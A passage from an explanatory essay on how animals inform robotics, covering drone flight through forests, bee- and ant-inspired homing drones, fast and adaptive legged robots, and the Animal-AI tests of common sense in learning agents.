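where t is its reaction time and a is how hard it can brake. With a reaction time of 0.05 seconds and braking of ten metres per second squared, a drone that first detects a twig two metres away can fly at no more than about 5.8 metres per second. If it detects the twig at one metre, the limit is four. At the Delft drone's top speed, it would need about 37 metres to stop. Swerving takes less room than stopping, but only if there is a clear space to swerve into. A racing drone can safely ignore this limit because it knows that nothing stands between the gates, apart from its opponents.

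### Twigs, leaves, wind and contact

The forest drones seem to have taken very little from birds. The lidar drone in Finland builds a map and searches it for a path, and Loquercio's network learned from a computer program. Some of the drones' behavior resembles that of birds, such as slowing down in clutter, but their designers arrived at it independently. Williams, the pigeon researcher, suggests in Harvard's *Why birds don't crash* that engineers could copy birds by building drones with adjustable wings, which could change shape to become more stable and leave the controller less to do. Engineers could test this by flying the same drone into poles with its wings in each posture.

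Drones still have trouble avoiding thin twigs. *CMRL* (2026) compares three learned policies among obstacles of different sizes. It attributes the two older policies' failures among the thinnest obstacles to missed detections rather than the amount of clutter. The new policy, which has a memory of what it has seen, succeeded at least 72% of the time among these obstacles, but that rate is still far too low for a real thicket. Ren's lidar drone can avoid thin wires, so better sensors may solve part of the problem.

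Leaves cause a different kind of error. When the Finnish drone blew leaves into the air around itself, its software sometimes registered the drone as being inside an obstacle. It then planned a path from the nearest free space instead of from the drone's true position, which could cause violent manoeuvres and a crash. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a small drone's policy transferred from simulation almost perfectly to courses made mainly of poles, but its success rate was lower on courses with plants, screens and block towers.

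Wind moves the branches as well as the drone. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports that swaying branches and leaves disturbed a drone's mapping, planning and control. That drone was designed to keep flying after losing a rotor, and its speed of 0.8 metres per second isn't typical of drones with all their rotors working. The drone that averaged seven metres per second in a forest avoided a single slowly moving obstacle in all ten real tests, but succeeded in only 64% of simulated flights among many moving obstacles. The Finnish flights all took place in calm weather. Flying animals can cope with rough air. *Turbulence causes kinematic and behavioural adjustments in a flapping flier* cites experiments in which orchid bees extended their legs and used 30% more power, and hummingbirds held their position by adjusting their bodies, tails and wingbeats.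 None of these tests compared a bird and a drone in the same windy forest.

Drones can survive some contact. The improved Finnish drone hit branches or other obstacles 26 times in 60 flights, and only six of those collisions ended in failure. But it was flying slowly, and its software treated everything it detected as something to avoid. Birds can take advantage of obstacles that give way. The panels in Bhagavatula's experiment were made of cloth, and the budgerigars sometimes pushed through an opening one centimetre wide, far narrower than their bodies. To find a route like that, a drone would have to judge, before touching any obstacles, which ones will bend.

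## Bees and ants finding their way home, and very small drones

A honeybee has only about a million neurons, yet it can find its hive from several kilometres away (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, 2026). The desert ant *Cataglyphis* makes foraging journeys of up to a kilometre and then walks straight back to its nest (van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon, *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots*, 2024). Both insects keep a running estimate of where home is and remember what places look like.

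### Adding up the journey

Biologists call the running estimate path integration. If an insect travels a distance dᵢ in direction ψᵢ on each stretch of its journey, its position relative to the nest is the sum

p = Σ dᵢ · (cos ψᵢ, sin ψᵢ)

The home vector, which gives the direction and distance back, is −p. An ant that walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north has a home vector of 30 metres west and 40 metres south, so the nest is 50 metres away in a straight line. Ants measure distance by counting their steps and by the optic flow of the ground beneath them. Flying insects also use optic flow, as Altshuler and Srinivasan explain. Ants get their direction from the sun and from the pattern of polarised light it produces in the sky.

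Ou and colleagues describe an experiment by Merkle and Wehner (2010), who caught desert ants ten metres from the nest and carried them in darkness to another site. From there the ants ran their home vector, which led them towards a spot where there was no nest, and then began to search. Their path integration had not included the move because they had not walked it. Merkle and Wehner found that ants adapt this search to how far they have foraged, which makes sense because a longer journey leaves them less certain of where the nest is.

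The uncertainty comes mostly from errors in heading. Suppose an animal or a drone travels straight out for a distance D, and its sense of direction shifts by an angle ε before it turns back. It then travels the same distance along the wrong line and ends up

2D · sin(ε/2)

away from home. With a shift of five degrees, it misses by 8.7 metres after going out 100 metres, and by 87 metres after going out a kilometre. (A constant error would do no harm, because it would cancel out on the way back.)

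Five degrees is a realistic error, since the drone that Ou and colleagues built drifts by about that much in 100 seconds. It works out its heading by adding up its turns, so every error stays in the total. A compass reading may also be wrong, but its error doesn't carry over to the next reading. If the errors are small and random and the speed is steady, going four times as far makes the sideways miss about eight times as large without a compass, and only twice as large with one.

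Stored views can correct the miss because their accuracy doesn't depend on how far the insect has travelled. In a model by the biologists Cartwright and Collett, a bee remembers where landmarks appear in its view from the goal, and later moves until they appear there again. This works only within a limited region around the goal, called the catchment area. A bee that recognises its surroundings anywhere within 100 metres of the hive can still find it after missing by 87 metres.

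### What bees do before they forage

Honeybees make one or more short learning flights around the hive before longer trips. In a 2015 study, Degen and colleagues used radar and a small transponder on each bee to track 184 of these flights by 115 bees, as well as 46 foraging flights by experienced bees.

Ou and colleagues reanalysed the recordings to find out whether bees fly differently once they are back in the area they have learned. They drew a circle around the hive with a radius 1.3 times the farthest distance a bee had reached on its learning flights. They then measured how winding each part of the return was, using

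τ = 1 − (straight-line distance / distance flown)

In 36 foraging flights, the average was 0.18 outside the circle (a path about 22% longer than a straight line) and 0.42 inside it (about 72% longer). The bees also slowed from 5.8 metres per second to 4.0.

This is what we would expect if bees rely on path integration until they are close to home and then steer by views they learned imperfectly. But a bee has to slow down to land anyway. The radar also tended to lose bees at the far end of their flights, and the gaps appear in the data as straight lines, so some returns may look straighter than they were. Only seven bees had a complete record from first learning flight to foraging. Ou and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and suggest disturbing a bee's path integration during its learning flights to see whether its later returns change.

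### A 56-gram drone that retraces its route

Van Dijk and colleagues, at TU Delft, combined path integration and stored views on a drone 12.5 centimetres across. It weighs 56 grams, including its panoramic camera, and its microcontroller has 192 kilobytes of memory. On the way out, the drone stores a snapshot every metre or two and records its movements between snapshots. On the way back, it uses path integration to get close to where it took the last snapshot, moves until its view matches, and then heads for the snapshot before that. Each match removes most of the error that has built up.

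The software averages each column of pixels, which turns the panorama into a single line of light and dark. It then describes the line as a sum of waves and keeps only the longest ones. The result takes up 16 bytes and preserves large vertical features such as doors, walls and trees. A 56-metre route needed 31 snapshots, which took up 0.65 kilobytes together with the movements between them.

The drone also flew with each method alone. With only path integration, it drifted noticeably over 100 metres of flying back and forth, whereas returning regularly to one snapshot kept the error small. With only snapshots, it consistently failed when they were a metre apart. It could follow the route when they were 25 centimetres apart, but it moved so slowly that the battery ran out before it finished. The drone and its sensors stayed the same throughout, so these results are good evidence that combining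 the two methods is worth copying.

Van Dijk and colleagues also found conditions in which the method fails. In one test, the drone returned to a snapshot from up to about two metres away in eight of nine attempts, but on the ninth it started too far out and flew the wrong way. It can't correct its position along a corridor with uniform walls, because the view hardly changes as it moves. It can't avoid obstacles, so the route has to stay clear. It also repeats every detour it made on the way out, whereas an ant would head straight home. The engineers don't think insects navigate in quite this way, because insects mostly use path integration and views at the same time instead of switching between them.

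### Bee-Nav

Two of the same engineers worked with Ou and colleagues on a drone that does return in a straight line. Their system, Bee-Nav, begins with a learning flight within a few metres of home. In the standard version, the drone plans 36 stops, takes a panoramic picture at each and labels it with the home vector from its path integration. A small neural network then learns to predict the vector from the picture. The labels are slightly wrong, but the flight is too short for the errors to grow much. The drone doesn't need to see its home or be told where home is.

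After a longer trip, the drone flies straight to where path integration places home. The network then estimates the remaining distance d and the direction. The drone turns that way, flies a step of

s = 0.13 · d + 0.1 metres

and takes another picture. If the network puts home five metres away, the drone flies 75 centimetres before checking again. The network's estimates can be quite poor without doing much harm, since a short step less than 90 degrees off course still usually brings the drone closer.

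The drone ended all 48 homing flights in a ten-metre indoor arena within half a metre of home. It did the same on all 17 complete trips with outbound flights of 30 to 110 metres, using a network of only 3.4 kilobytes.

Flights of 200 to 600 metres at a large, open test site were harder. The drone needed a 42-kilobyte network, and the engineers had to place objects on the ground as landmarks. It succeeded in four of five flights in light wind, two of four in strong wind, and one further flight of 600 metres. Because this is only seven successes in ten flights, the true success rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

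Strong wind tilted the drone by up to 30 degrees, which distorted its panoramic view, and sun glare confused the network. A referee quoted in the *Peer Review File* (2026) noticed that the drone appeared to have already returned to the learned area in the failed flights. If so, path integration had worked well enough and the visual memory had failed, so a steadier camera would have helped more than a compass.

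### What the engineers took from insects

Bee-Nav uses an insect's overall strategy, but its network is ordinary machine learning. The engineers mostly trained it on a laptop, though training on the drone's own computer also worked in the indoor arena. Ou and colleagues compared it in simulation with a network modelled on the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain thought to store views. The insect-like network found its way home along winding paths among simple geometric shapes, but it often got stuck in a simulated forest. Bee-Nav's smallest network did well in both. The insect-like network is a much simplified version of the real circuit, so its failure is weak evidence about how well a bee's brain works.

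Copying a detail of wasp flight made the drone's network better at estimating the direction of home. The engineers first had the drone fly a spiral around its home, which kept the same side of the drone facing home, so the network could use part of the drone, such as its antenna, as a false cue to where home was. When the drone instead reversed direction at the end of each arc, as some wasps do when inspecting their nests, the network's average error in direction fell from 17.2 degrees to 6.7. This is a good reason to copy the flight pattern, but wasps may fly that way for a different reason.

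Bee-Nav also fits Kaelbling's hypothesis that built-in structure lets a robot learn faster with less data. Its designers decided that the network should learn a home vector and that path integration should supply the training targets. This lets the drone learn a new place from a few dozen pictures, which the software rotates to produce many more examples. Nobody has tested whether a system without this structure would eventually do better, as Sutton would expect.

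### Comparing a home vector with a map

Robots that navigate without GPS usually rely on SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), building a detailed map while working out their own position on it. When Ou and colleagues ran a popular SLAM program on video from one of their indoor test halls, the map took up about 600 megabytes. That is about 14,000 times as much memory as the larger Bee-Nav network, or about 4,500 times as much if the network's input image is included.

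The comparison overstates Bee-Nav's advantage. A robot with a map can plan the shortest clear route between any two places on it, and the map may be useful in itself, while Bee-Nav can only bring a drone back to one home. There are also much smaller mapping systems, such as NanoSLAM, which runs on a tiny drone and needs about 500 kilobytes, roughly four times as much as Bee-Nav with its picture. However, its engineers showed it working only in an arena of four metres by five, and its computing needs grow faster than the distance it covers.

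The referees questioned how much saving memory matters, since a cheap memory card can hold a large map. The engineers replied in the *Peer Review File* that a smaller network also allows a lighter, cheaper computer that uses less power. Bee-Nav's Raspberry Pi weighs 46 grams, draws at most 6.4 watts and costs about $35. The kind of computer that can run detailed visual mapping weighs about 100 grams with its fan and circuit board, draws 10 to 25 watts and costs around $700.

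Weight is probably the strongest of these arguments for a very small drone. Even the Raspberry Pi would nearly double the weight of van Dijk's drone, so Bee-Nav still needs a lighter computer before it can fly on a drone that size. In Scientific American's *Tiny robot drones learn to navigate the world like honeybees*, Guido de Croon, who worked on both drones, says Bee-Nav would easily fit on a drone of 50 or even 30 grams. The engineers expect that a newer microcontroller could run the network on a few hundred milliwatts.

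### When a small brain is a useful guide

Insects are a promising guide for machines with little power or memory because they face similar limits and still get home. They need so little partly because they are specialised. The European Commission describes a chip, inspired by the bee's brain, that works out its position from a light sensor and its speed. Mikkelsen, one of the researchers, says it "can only do one task" but uses extremely little energy.

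A robot that can easily carry a powerful computer has much less reason to accept this trade. A self-driving car has room for a 600-megabyte map and would lose a great deal by giving it up. Even a small drone may not need insect methods outdoors if it has a reliable GPS signal. Delft's MAVLab acknowledges in *Ant insights lead to robot navigation breakthrough* that its ant-inspired drone can do less than the best navigation systems, but suggests that returning to base is enough for jobs such as tracking stock in a warehouse.

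Some of what insects do could help larger robots too. Ou and colleagues simulated 1,000 search flights to find out how large an area a drone must learn in order to return to it 99% of the time. With their own drone's path integration, it was 3.84% of the total flight area, a circle whose radius is still about a fifth of the drone's range. A more accurate method that needs much more computing reduced the area to 0.74%, but a simpler insect-inspired method with a compass reduced it to 0.24%. A cheap sensor helped more than a lot of extra computing, and a robot of any size can carry a compass.

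Insects' methods also have weaknesses that a drone may share. MAVLab's *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate* proposes using Bee-Nav drones to monitor greenhouses, but the engineers told the referees that bumblebees already have trouble there. The bees take much longer to find their box when it stands at the end of a row of plants that looks much like the others, so growers put a conspicuous object nearby. A drone that relies on views would probably need the same help. It would also need a separate system for avoiding obstacles. Bee-Nav has a basic one that uses distance sensors. It got the drone around two poles and a short wall, a much simpler test than flying through dense plants.

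One referee pointed out that path integration can also fail suddenly instead of drifting gradually. A robot with a map of the whole area might recognise where it was. Merkle and Wehner's ants had no such map, but they started searching when they couldn't find the nest. Bee-Nav doesn't yet have a search routine, so a drone that ends up too far outside its learned area is likely to stay lost.

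## Running over broken ground: legged animals and legged robots

Agile movement doesn't need a large brain either. One species of parasitic wasp breaks down more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as a pupa, yet the adult can fly, feed and find a host. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden (2024) takes the wasp as a sign that robots with the right bodies could do far more with far less computing, if engineers knew how to use those bodies.

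Samuel Burden, a roboticist at the University of Washington, wrote this in a commentary on a review of legged running. The review, *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024), compares runners on range, agility and robustness, which is the ability to maintain range and agility when the body or the ground changes. It finds that animals do better on all three. A robot called Ranger once walked 65 kilometres on a single battery charge, using half as much energy for its weight as a walking person. But it walked on a smooth track and could have tripped on a small rock, whereas animals can run over bumps taller than themselves.

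### Comparing the parts

Burden and colleagues compared animals and robots part by part to find the cause. These are some of their figures, mostly for runners heavier than a kilogram.

| Part | Where animals do better | Where machines do better |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat supplies about 50 times as much energy per kilogram as a battery, and more than twice as much as engine fuel | Batteries deliver energy faster, and a petrol tank refills about ten times as fast as an animal digests food |
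| Frame | Bone has a fine structure that resists cracks | For its density, carbon fibre is three to five times as stiff as bone and about ten times as strong |
| Actuation | Muscle produces two to five times as much torque per kilogram as a motor without gears | Motors produce at least ten times as much power per kilogram, at over 90% efficiency against about 30% for muscle |
| Sensing | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors, while a robot has a handful of sensors | The best strain gauges detect much smaller forces than any animal can |
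| Control | Brains have far more neurons and connections than artificial networks of a similar kind | Signals reach their destination at least 1,000 times sooner, relative to the time a limb takes to swing |

Some of the animals' advantages are easy to offset. Gears and springs can make up the difference in torque, and fat matters much less if a robot can recharge on the way. Burden and colleagues accept that the remaining differences explain part of the gap between animals and robots, especially for robots the size of insects, but doubt that they explain most of it.

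They imagine a cyborg that combines the best parts of animals and machines. It burns fat, moves with muscles, has carbon-fibre bones and sensors all over its body, and sends signals along wires to an enormous neural network. They suspect that engineers still couldn't make it run like an animal, even in a simulator where nothing breaks and the controller has perfect information. By elimination, they conclude that animals' main advantage comes from how their parts work together.

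Nobody has run this experiment, so the conclusion is less certain than the figures that lead up to it. There is also no agreed way to measure the gap. Burden writes that existing metrics don't capture agility or robustness well, and that the team kept its overall ranking coarse partly to avoid embarrassing colleagues who build robots.

If the argument is right, we shouldn't blame the gap on weak motors or slow computers. The simulated cyborg has ideal parts, so it must lack a good arrangement of those parts or a good policy for moving them. Burden and colleagues count both as problems of integration, because there are far too many possible bodies and policies to try them all. The gap may still be partly a problem for AI, since finding policies is a large part of what AI researchers in robotics do.

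### Faster running with ordinary motors

Engineers can learn more about the cause by improving the policy and the body separately. Better policies have helped. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a more accurate simulator raised the top speed of the four-legged robot Spot from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second. A more realistic model of the motors made another robot, HOUND, 44% faster.

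Tao and colleagues focused on the robot's body. Their 36-kilogram robot, BP2, ran at 10.74 metres per second on concrete, making it the first legged robot to exceed ten. Its hind-leg motors peaked at 1,620 and 1,765 watts. HOUND's peaked at about 1,706 watts, but that robot reached only 6.5 metres per second.

Engineers usually make a robot's legs as light as possible so that they are easy to swing, but cheetahs and greyhounds have quite heavy legs. Tao and colleagues illustrate why this may not slow them down with two pendulums hanging from a beam that can slide. When the pendulums swing forward, the beam recoils backwards, which does some of the motors' work. If the swings are small and in step, and we leave out gravity, the torque that each pendulum needs is

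τ = m · l² · α · M / (M + 2m)

Here m is the mass of each pendulum, l is its length, α is its angular acceleration and M is the mass of the beam. On a fixed beam, the torque would be m · l² · α. If each pendulum weighs as much as the beam, the recoil cuts the torque to a third of that. Heavier pendulums produce more torque, but doubling their mass from there raises it by only 20%.

A running robot's legs don't all swing in step, so Tao and colleagues computed the forces over a full stride. At ten metres per second, reversing the thigh's swing at one point in the stride takes about 250 newton-metres of torque, 2.5 times the most its motor can produce. The movement of the rest of the body helps make up the difference.

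This supports Burden and colleagues' view that the arrangement of the parts matters a great deal. It doesn't show how much of BP2's speed comes from the recoil, because the robot also has springs in its legs, cleats on its feet and gears selected by computer along with the running motion. The engineers could measure the recoil's contribution by racing BP2 against a version with lighter legs.

Animals of BP2's size are still faster. Tao and colleagues use a formula for the top speed of mammals,

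v = 25.5 · m^0.26 · (1 − e^(−22 · m^(−0.6)))

with v in kilometres per hour and m in kilograms. The first part grows with body size and the bracket shrinks, which is why the fastest mammals are of medium size. For 36 kilograms, the formula gives about 60 kilometres per hour. BP2 reached 39 outdoors and 48 on a treadmill.

BP2 ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds, compared with 11.2 for a professional sprinter and 16.1 for untrained adults. It lost nearly all of the one-second difference to the sprinter in the first five metres, where even the untrained adults accelerated harder. On the treadmill it stayed above ten metres per second for 86 seconds, while its most heavily loaded hip joint heated up by about 1.8 degrees per second. BP2 ran only in a straight line on flat surfaces in these tests, and the model used to design it doesn't cover turning.

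### A body that swings by itself

The body can also help coordinate the legs. Schmidt, Calzolari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the German Aerospace Center built eBert, a robot that weighs about as much as a small dog and has a spring in each of its 12 joints (*Exploring Nonlinear Body Oscillations for Natural Quadruped Gaits*, 2026). Burden and colleagues had singled out this kind of joint, driven by a motor through a spring, as a good small-scale example of integration.

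A person pushing a child on a swing only has to replace the energy that the swing loses, because gravity and the length of the ropes determine how it moves. A robot standing on springs can also swing in particular ways, called its natural modes. Schmidt and colleagues calculated six for eBert:

- swaying sideways while rolling
- rocking forward and back while pitching
- twisting from side to side
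- bouncing up and down
- pitching on the spot
- rolling on the spot

Engineers often calculate such modes by assuming small movements. eBert's movements are large enough that a mode's rhythm and shape change with its energy, so the team needed more general methods.

The controller is very simple. It waits until the body stops at the end of a swing, then has the motors push briefly in the direction of the mode. As the pushes get stronger, eBert's feet begin to leave the ground in a pattern that depends on the mode. Twisting lifts diagonal pairs of feet, as in a horse's trot. Sideways rocking lifts both feet on one side, as when a camel paces, and bouncing lifts all four.

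To turn these movements into gaits, the engineers added a command that swings the lifted feet forward. Bouncing didn't need this command because the robot's forward lean was enough. A computer found suitable step sizes for each mode in 100 to 200 simulated trials, and the engineers repeated the tuning on the robot. Four of the six modes became gaits on the physical eBert. The other two, which should have produced bounding, failed because the drive belts slipped.

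This robot's body largely determines which feet move together and at what rhythm, so the computer had to find only four numbers for the step and one for the strength of the push.

The announcement of the work, TUM's *How researchers learn from animals* (2026), claims that such movements "can reduce energy requirements by up to 80%". The paper doesn't show that. Its 80% is a value of

η = 1 − W_motor / W_joint

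where W_joint is the positive work done at the joints in one cycle and W_motor is the part that the motors supply. If the joints do ten joules of work and the motors supply two, η is 80%. Some modes reached about this value while eBert swayed on the spot with its feet on the ground. A stiff robot might not sway at all, and would then have no such energy to recover. Schmidt and colleagues write that they have not yet evaluated how efficient the gaits are. Beck (2026), in *Was ein vierbeiniger Roboter vom Wolf lernen kann*, also points out that the figure doesn't tell us how much electricity a robot uses overall. TUM's announcement names the journal as *Nature*, while Beck gives it as *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which is a separate journal.

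An earlier robot with elastic legs provides better evidence of an energy saving. Ruppert and Badri-Spröwitz (2022) built a four-legged robot called Morti that learned to walk within an hour by adjusting its controller to suit its mechanics. Its energy efficiency improved by 42%, although the training did not reward saving energy.

eBert's legs make up less than a tenth of its weight, the opposite of what Tao and colleagues recommend for sprinting. Both designs can make sense. Light legs disturb the body's swing less when they hit the ground, while heavy ones exchange more energy with the body at high speed. Soft springs have a cost too, since they make the legs vibrate when the feet lift off, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that stiffer motors imitating springs could place the feet more precisely. They walked eBert only on flat ground.

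### Walking where the map is wrong

On broken ground, a foot may slip or land sooner or later than expected. When an animal moves very rapidly, much of its response comes from the mechanics of its body because its nerves are slow, as *Kinetic energy fluctuation-driven locomotor transitions on potential energy landscapes* (2023) notes. Many robots that walk outdoors now respond using learned policies.

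*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of ANYmal, a well-known four-legged robot from ETH Zurich. Many simulated copies of the robot practised on randomly generated slopes, steps and rough ground, with varying friction and occasional pushes. Burden and colleagues count such pooled practice among robots' advantages over animals, since no animal can pass its experience directly to another.

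The training had two stages, much like that of Loquercio's forest drone. A "teacher" policy learned to walk by reinforcement learning with perfect information about the terrain. A "student" policy then learned to imitate it using only the movement of the robot's body and joints and an imperfect height map from its cameras or lidar. During training, the engineers sometimes added small errors to the map, sometimes shifted its heights, and sometimes made it useless.

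The student therefore had to learn when to rely on the map. In simplified form, its network combines the two sources as

b = c + α · e

where b is the robot's overall estimate of its situation, c comes mainly from the body and joints, and e comes from the map. The network also sets α, which lies between zero and one. Tall grass can look like solid ground on the map. When a foot goes straight through it, the joint readings no longer match the map, so α can drop and the robot walks mostly by feel.

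With this policy, ANYmal hiked up Mount Etzel in Switzerland, climbing 120 metres in 31 minutes without a fall. The signposted time for human hikers is 35 minutes. This is a good result for a robot that has almost no touch sensors and must infer most of what its feet are touching from its joints.

Later robots moved faster and could jump. In *ANYmal parkour* (2024), Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues trained separate policies for walking, jumping, crouching and climbing up and down, plus one that chose between them. ANYmal crossed obstacle courses at up to two metres per second. In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), Kim, Oh and colleagues combined a planner that chose where each foot should land with a learned policy that carried out the steps. Their robot, Raibo, ran over stepping stones at about four metres per second, jumped a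 gap of 1.3 metres and ran along a vertical wall.

That is less than 40% of BP2's speed on concrete, which gives some idea of how much harder it is to run where only some places will hold a foot. But the two robots have different bodies, so the ground isn't the only reason for the difference. To compare Raibo with a goat, we would also need to know how often each falls per kilometre of similar rock.

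None of these policies came from studying how an animal controls its legs. Animals had more influence on the robot Clarence, which researchers in Leeds and London taught to switch between trotting, running, bounding and other gaits. According to the University of Leeds' *Meet Clarence, the animal-inspired robot making a world-first leap*, mammals switch gaits to save energy, keep their balance or react quickly to a threat, and the researchers used this idea to get Clarence across unfamiliar terrain.

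### Losing a leg

Injury changes the body, so a policy that worked before may no longer work. Burden and colleagues point out that many lizards and insects shed a limb or tail on purpose to distract a predator. Insects lose legs so often that some biologists think of the extra ones as spares. By contrast, a robot's range and agility drop sharply when a limb is damaged.

Engineers have given robots spare legs as well. *Robust control for multi-legged elongate robots in noisy environments* (2025) describes how additional legs can make a robot more stable, and gives the six-legged RHex as an early example. But spare legs are only useful after an injury if the remaining legs change how they work together. A walking cockroach usually stands on three legs at a time, the front and hind legs on one side and the middle leg on the other. Without its middle legs, the same pattern would leave it standing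 on two legs on the same side. When Hughes removed the middle legs of cockroaches for *The Co-ordination of Insect Movements* (1957), the insects switched to moving diagonal pairs of legs together, as a trotting horse does.

Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a way to find a new gait in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). Before any damage, a computer simulated the intact robot and collected about 13,000 good gaits that differed in how much they used each leg. After an injury, the robot tried out gaits from this collection, each time choosing the gait x with the highest value of

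μ(x) + κ · σ(x)

where μ is the gait's predicted speed, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ sets how much the robot explores. If a gait that depends on the broken leg turns out to be slow, the predictions for similar gaits fall too, so the robot soon moves on to a different kind. It stops once a gait it has tried is at least 90% as fast as the best prediction for any of them. The robot usually found a gait that worked in under two minutes, without having to work out which part was broken.

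Two minutes is quick for a machine. The robot was this fast because it had thousands of alternatives ready before it was damaged and needed only a few trials to choose between them.

A more recent policy needs no separate search. For *LocoFormer* (2025), Liu, Pathak and Agarwal trained a single network in simulation on a huge variety of randomly generated robots, some with legs and some with wheels. The network's memory is unusually long, so it retains earlier attempts even after a fall. It can control robots that weren't in its training and cope with added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases the robot falls at first and then does better on later attempts, even though the network's connections don't change. The network uses its record of the failed attempts to infer what kind of body it now has.

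Training on so many different bodies has in effect prepared a policy like this for injury. Evolution may have prepared cockroaches in a similar way, since their ancestors must often have lost legs. Reflexes that respond to the load on each leg could produce an injured cockroach's new gait without the insect having to learn it. If so, the cockroach would be a good example of useful innate structure.

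It is hard to tell from this evidence how far behind the robots are. Burden and colleagues mostly compare whether a runner can carry on at all, but an animal that carries on after losing a leg may still be much slower. An insect and a six-legged robot would be the easiest pair to compare. Researchers could disable the same leg on both, then measure how much of its speed each keeps on rough ground and how many steps it needs to recover.

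## Giving AI the tests used on animals

Watching a cockroach walk after it has lost a leg shows how well it copes. It is harder to find out what an animal knows about objects, because it can't tell us. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, test this knowledge by putting food where an animal can reach it only if it understands something about its surroundings.

In a detour task, food sits behind a barrier, and the animal has to move away from the food to reach it. In the cylinder task, the food is in a transparent tube lying crosswise, so an animal that heads straight for it hits the wall. Other tests hide food while the animal watches, or require the animal to infer where food is from where it isn't. Tests of support use falling food. If the food drops into a sloping pipe, animals often search directly below where it was dropped, as though the pipe weren't there.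 Tool tasks include pulling in food on a string and moving a box to reach a banana.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

*Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Seed and colleagues gave rooks a trap-tube, a clear tube containing food and a stick. Moving the stick one way brings the food out, but moving it the other way drops the food into a trap, where it is lost.

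A rook that gets the food every time may only have learned to pull to the left. Moving the trap to the other side would make that habit fail, but the bird might instead have learned to pull away from anything that looks like the trap. Seed and colleagues therefore gave the birds new tubes with the same working parts in different arrangements. Habits learned on the first tube would fail on these, but a bird that knew unsupported food falls could still work out what to do. Some of the rooks succeeded within a few trials. Success on the first trial would have been stronger evidence, since a clever bird can learn a new habit quickly.

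Failing such a control can be misleading too. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) mentions a version of the trap-tube task with the trap on top of the tube, where it has no effect. Some adult humans still avoid the trap, although they know that food doesn't fall upwards.

### The case for starting with animal common sense

Researchers have usually used language to test machines for common sense. In the sentence "The falling rock smashed the bottle because it was heavy", "it" means the rock. If we change "heavy" to "fragile", "it" means the bottle. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a reader needs to know about objects, motion, space and causes to work this out. They argue that AI researchers should aim for that knowledge first and come to language later, because many animals have some of it without any language.

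They also argue that a few general principles cover many situations. One is that a solid surface blocks other solid things, which is why a squirrel has to crack a nut to eat it and why a cup is good for carrying things. Another is that things fall unless something stops them. Together, they explain tables, stairs and stacks of blocks. A machine that understood these principles could deal sensibly with unfamiliar objects.

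In 2020, Shanahan and colleagues thought systems trained only on text might never match people at this, because their words had no connection to experience. Language models have since become very good at sentences like the one about the rock. This weakens the claim that a machine has to handle objects before it can talk about them, much as AI's success in mathematics weakens Brooks's argument for starting with robots.

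Their advice about testing still holds, because it doesn't depend on the order in which machines acquire abilities. They argue that a high score on training tasks is very poor evidence of understanding, since an agent can learn to exploit patterns in the pixels without treating anything as an object. Evidence of understanding should come from tasks quite unlike those used in training, which the agent should solve at once or after a few attempts.

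### The Animal-AI Olympics

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated arena for this kind of testing. The arena is square, fenced and 40 units across, and experimenters can fill it with walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes and food. The agent is a ball one unit wide that sees through a single camera and senses its own speed. At each step it can push itself forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn six degrees left, six degrees right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions.

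The food is green and yellow balls. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the test in failure. The agent loses points as time passes and for standing on an orange patch. It passes if it finishes with more than a set number of points, which usually means getting all the food it can within the time limit.

The environment was the basis for a 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. About 60 teams had four months to train an agent in any arenas they chose to build. The competition had 300 tests, each in three slightly different versions, and the organisers kept all 900 secret. Entrants knew only the names of the ten categories and a short description of each, according to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*.

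Keeping the tests secret mattered because agents can do well on familiar problems but badly on similar, unfamiliar ones. Beyret and colleagues trained an agent on mazes made of two-by-two grids of rooms until it solved 99% of new ones. It then solved 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of mazes with scrambled walls and 41% of circular mazes.

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) sorts the results into twelve types of task and compares the entries with a simple hand-written program that adds up the colours on each side of its view, then steers towards food and away from danger. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. The averages cover the entries that beat the simple program overall.

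| Type of task | Simple program | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Mazes with several arms | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Inferring where food must be | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Waiting for better food | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Hidden food | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
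| Comparing amounts | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tools | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Changed colours and odd surroundings | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Lights going out | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

Different entries had the best scores in different rows. For example, an entry called cso did best in the Y-shaped mazes, according to the Animal-AI Olympics site, but didn't win the competition. An imaginary agent with the best score in every row would have passed only about 49% of the 900 tests. The simple program passed about 28%.

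Oddly, the average entry did worse on support and gravity than a program that only compares colours. Many agents failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground and had never learned that a green ball is food wherever it appears.

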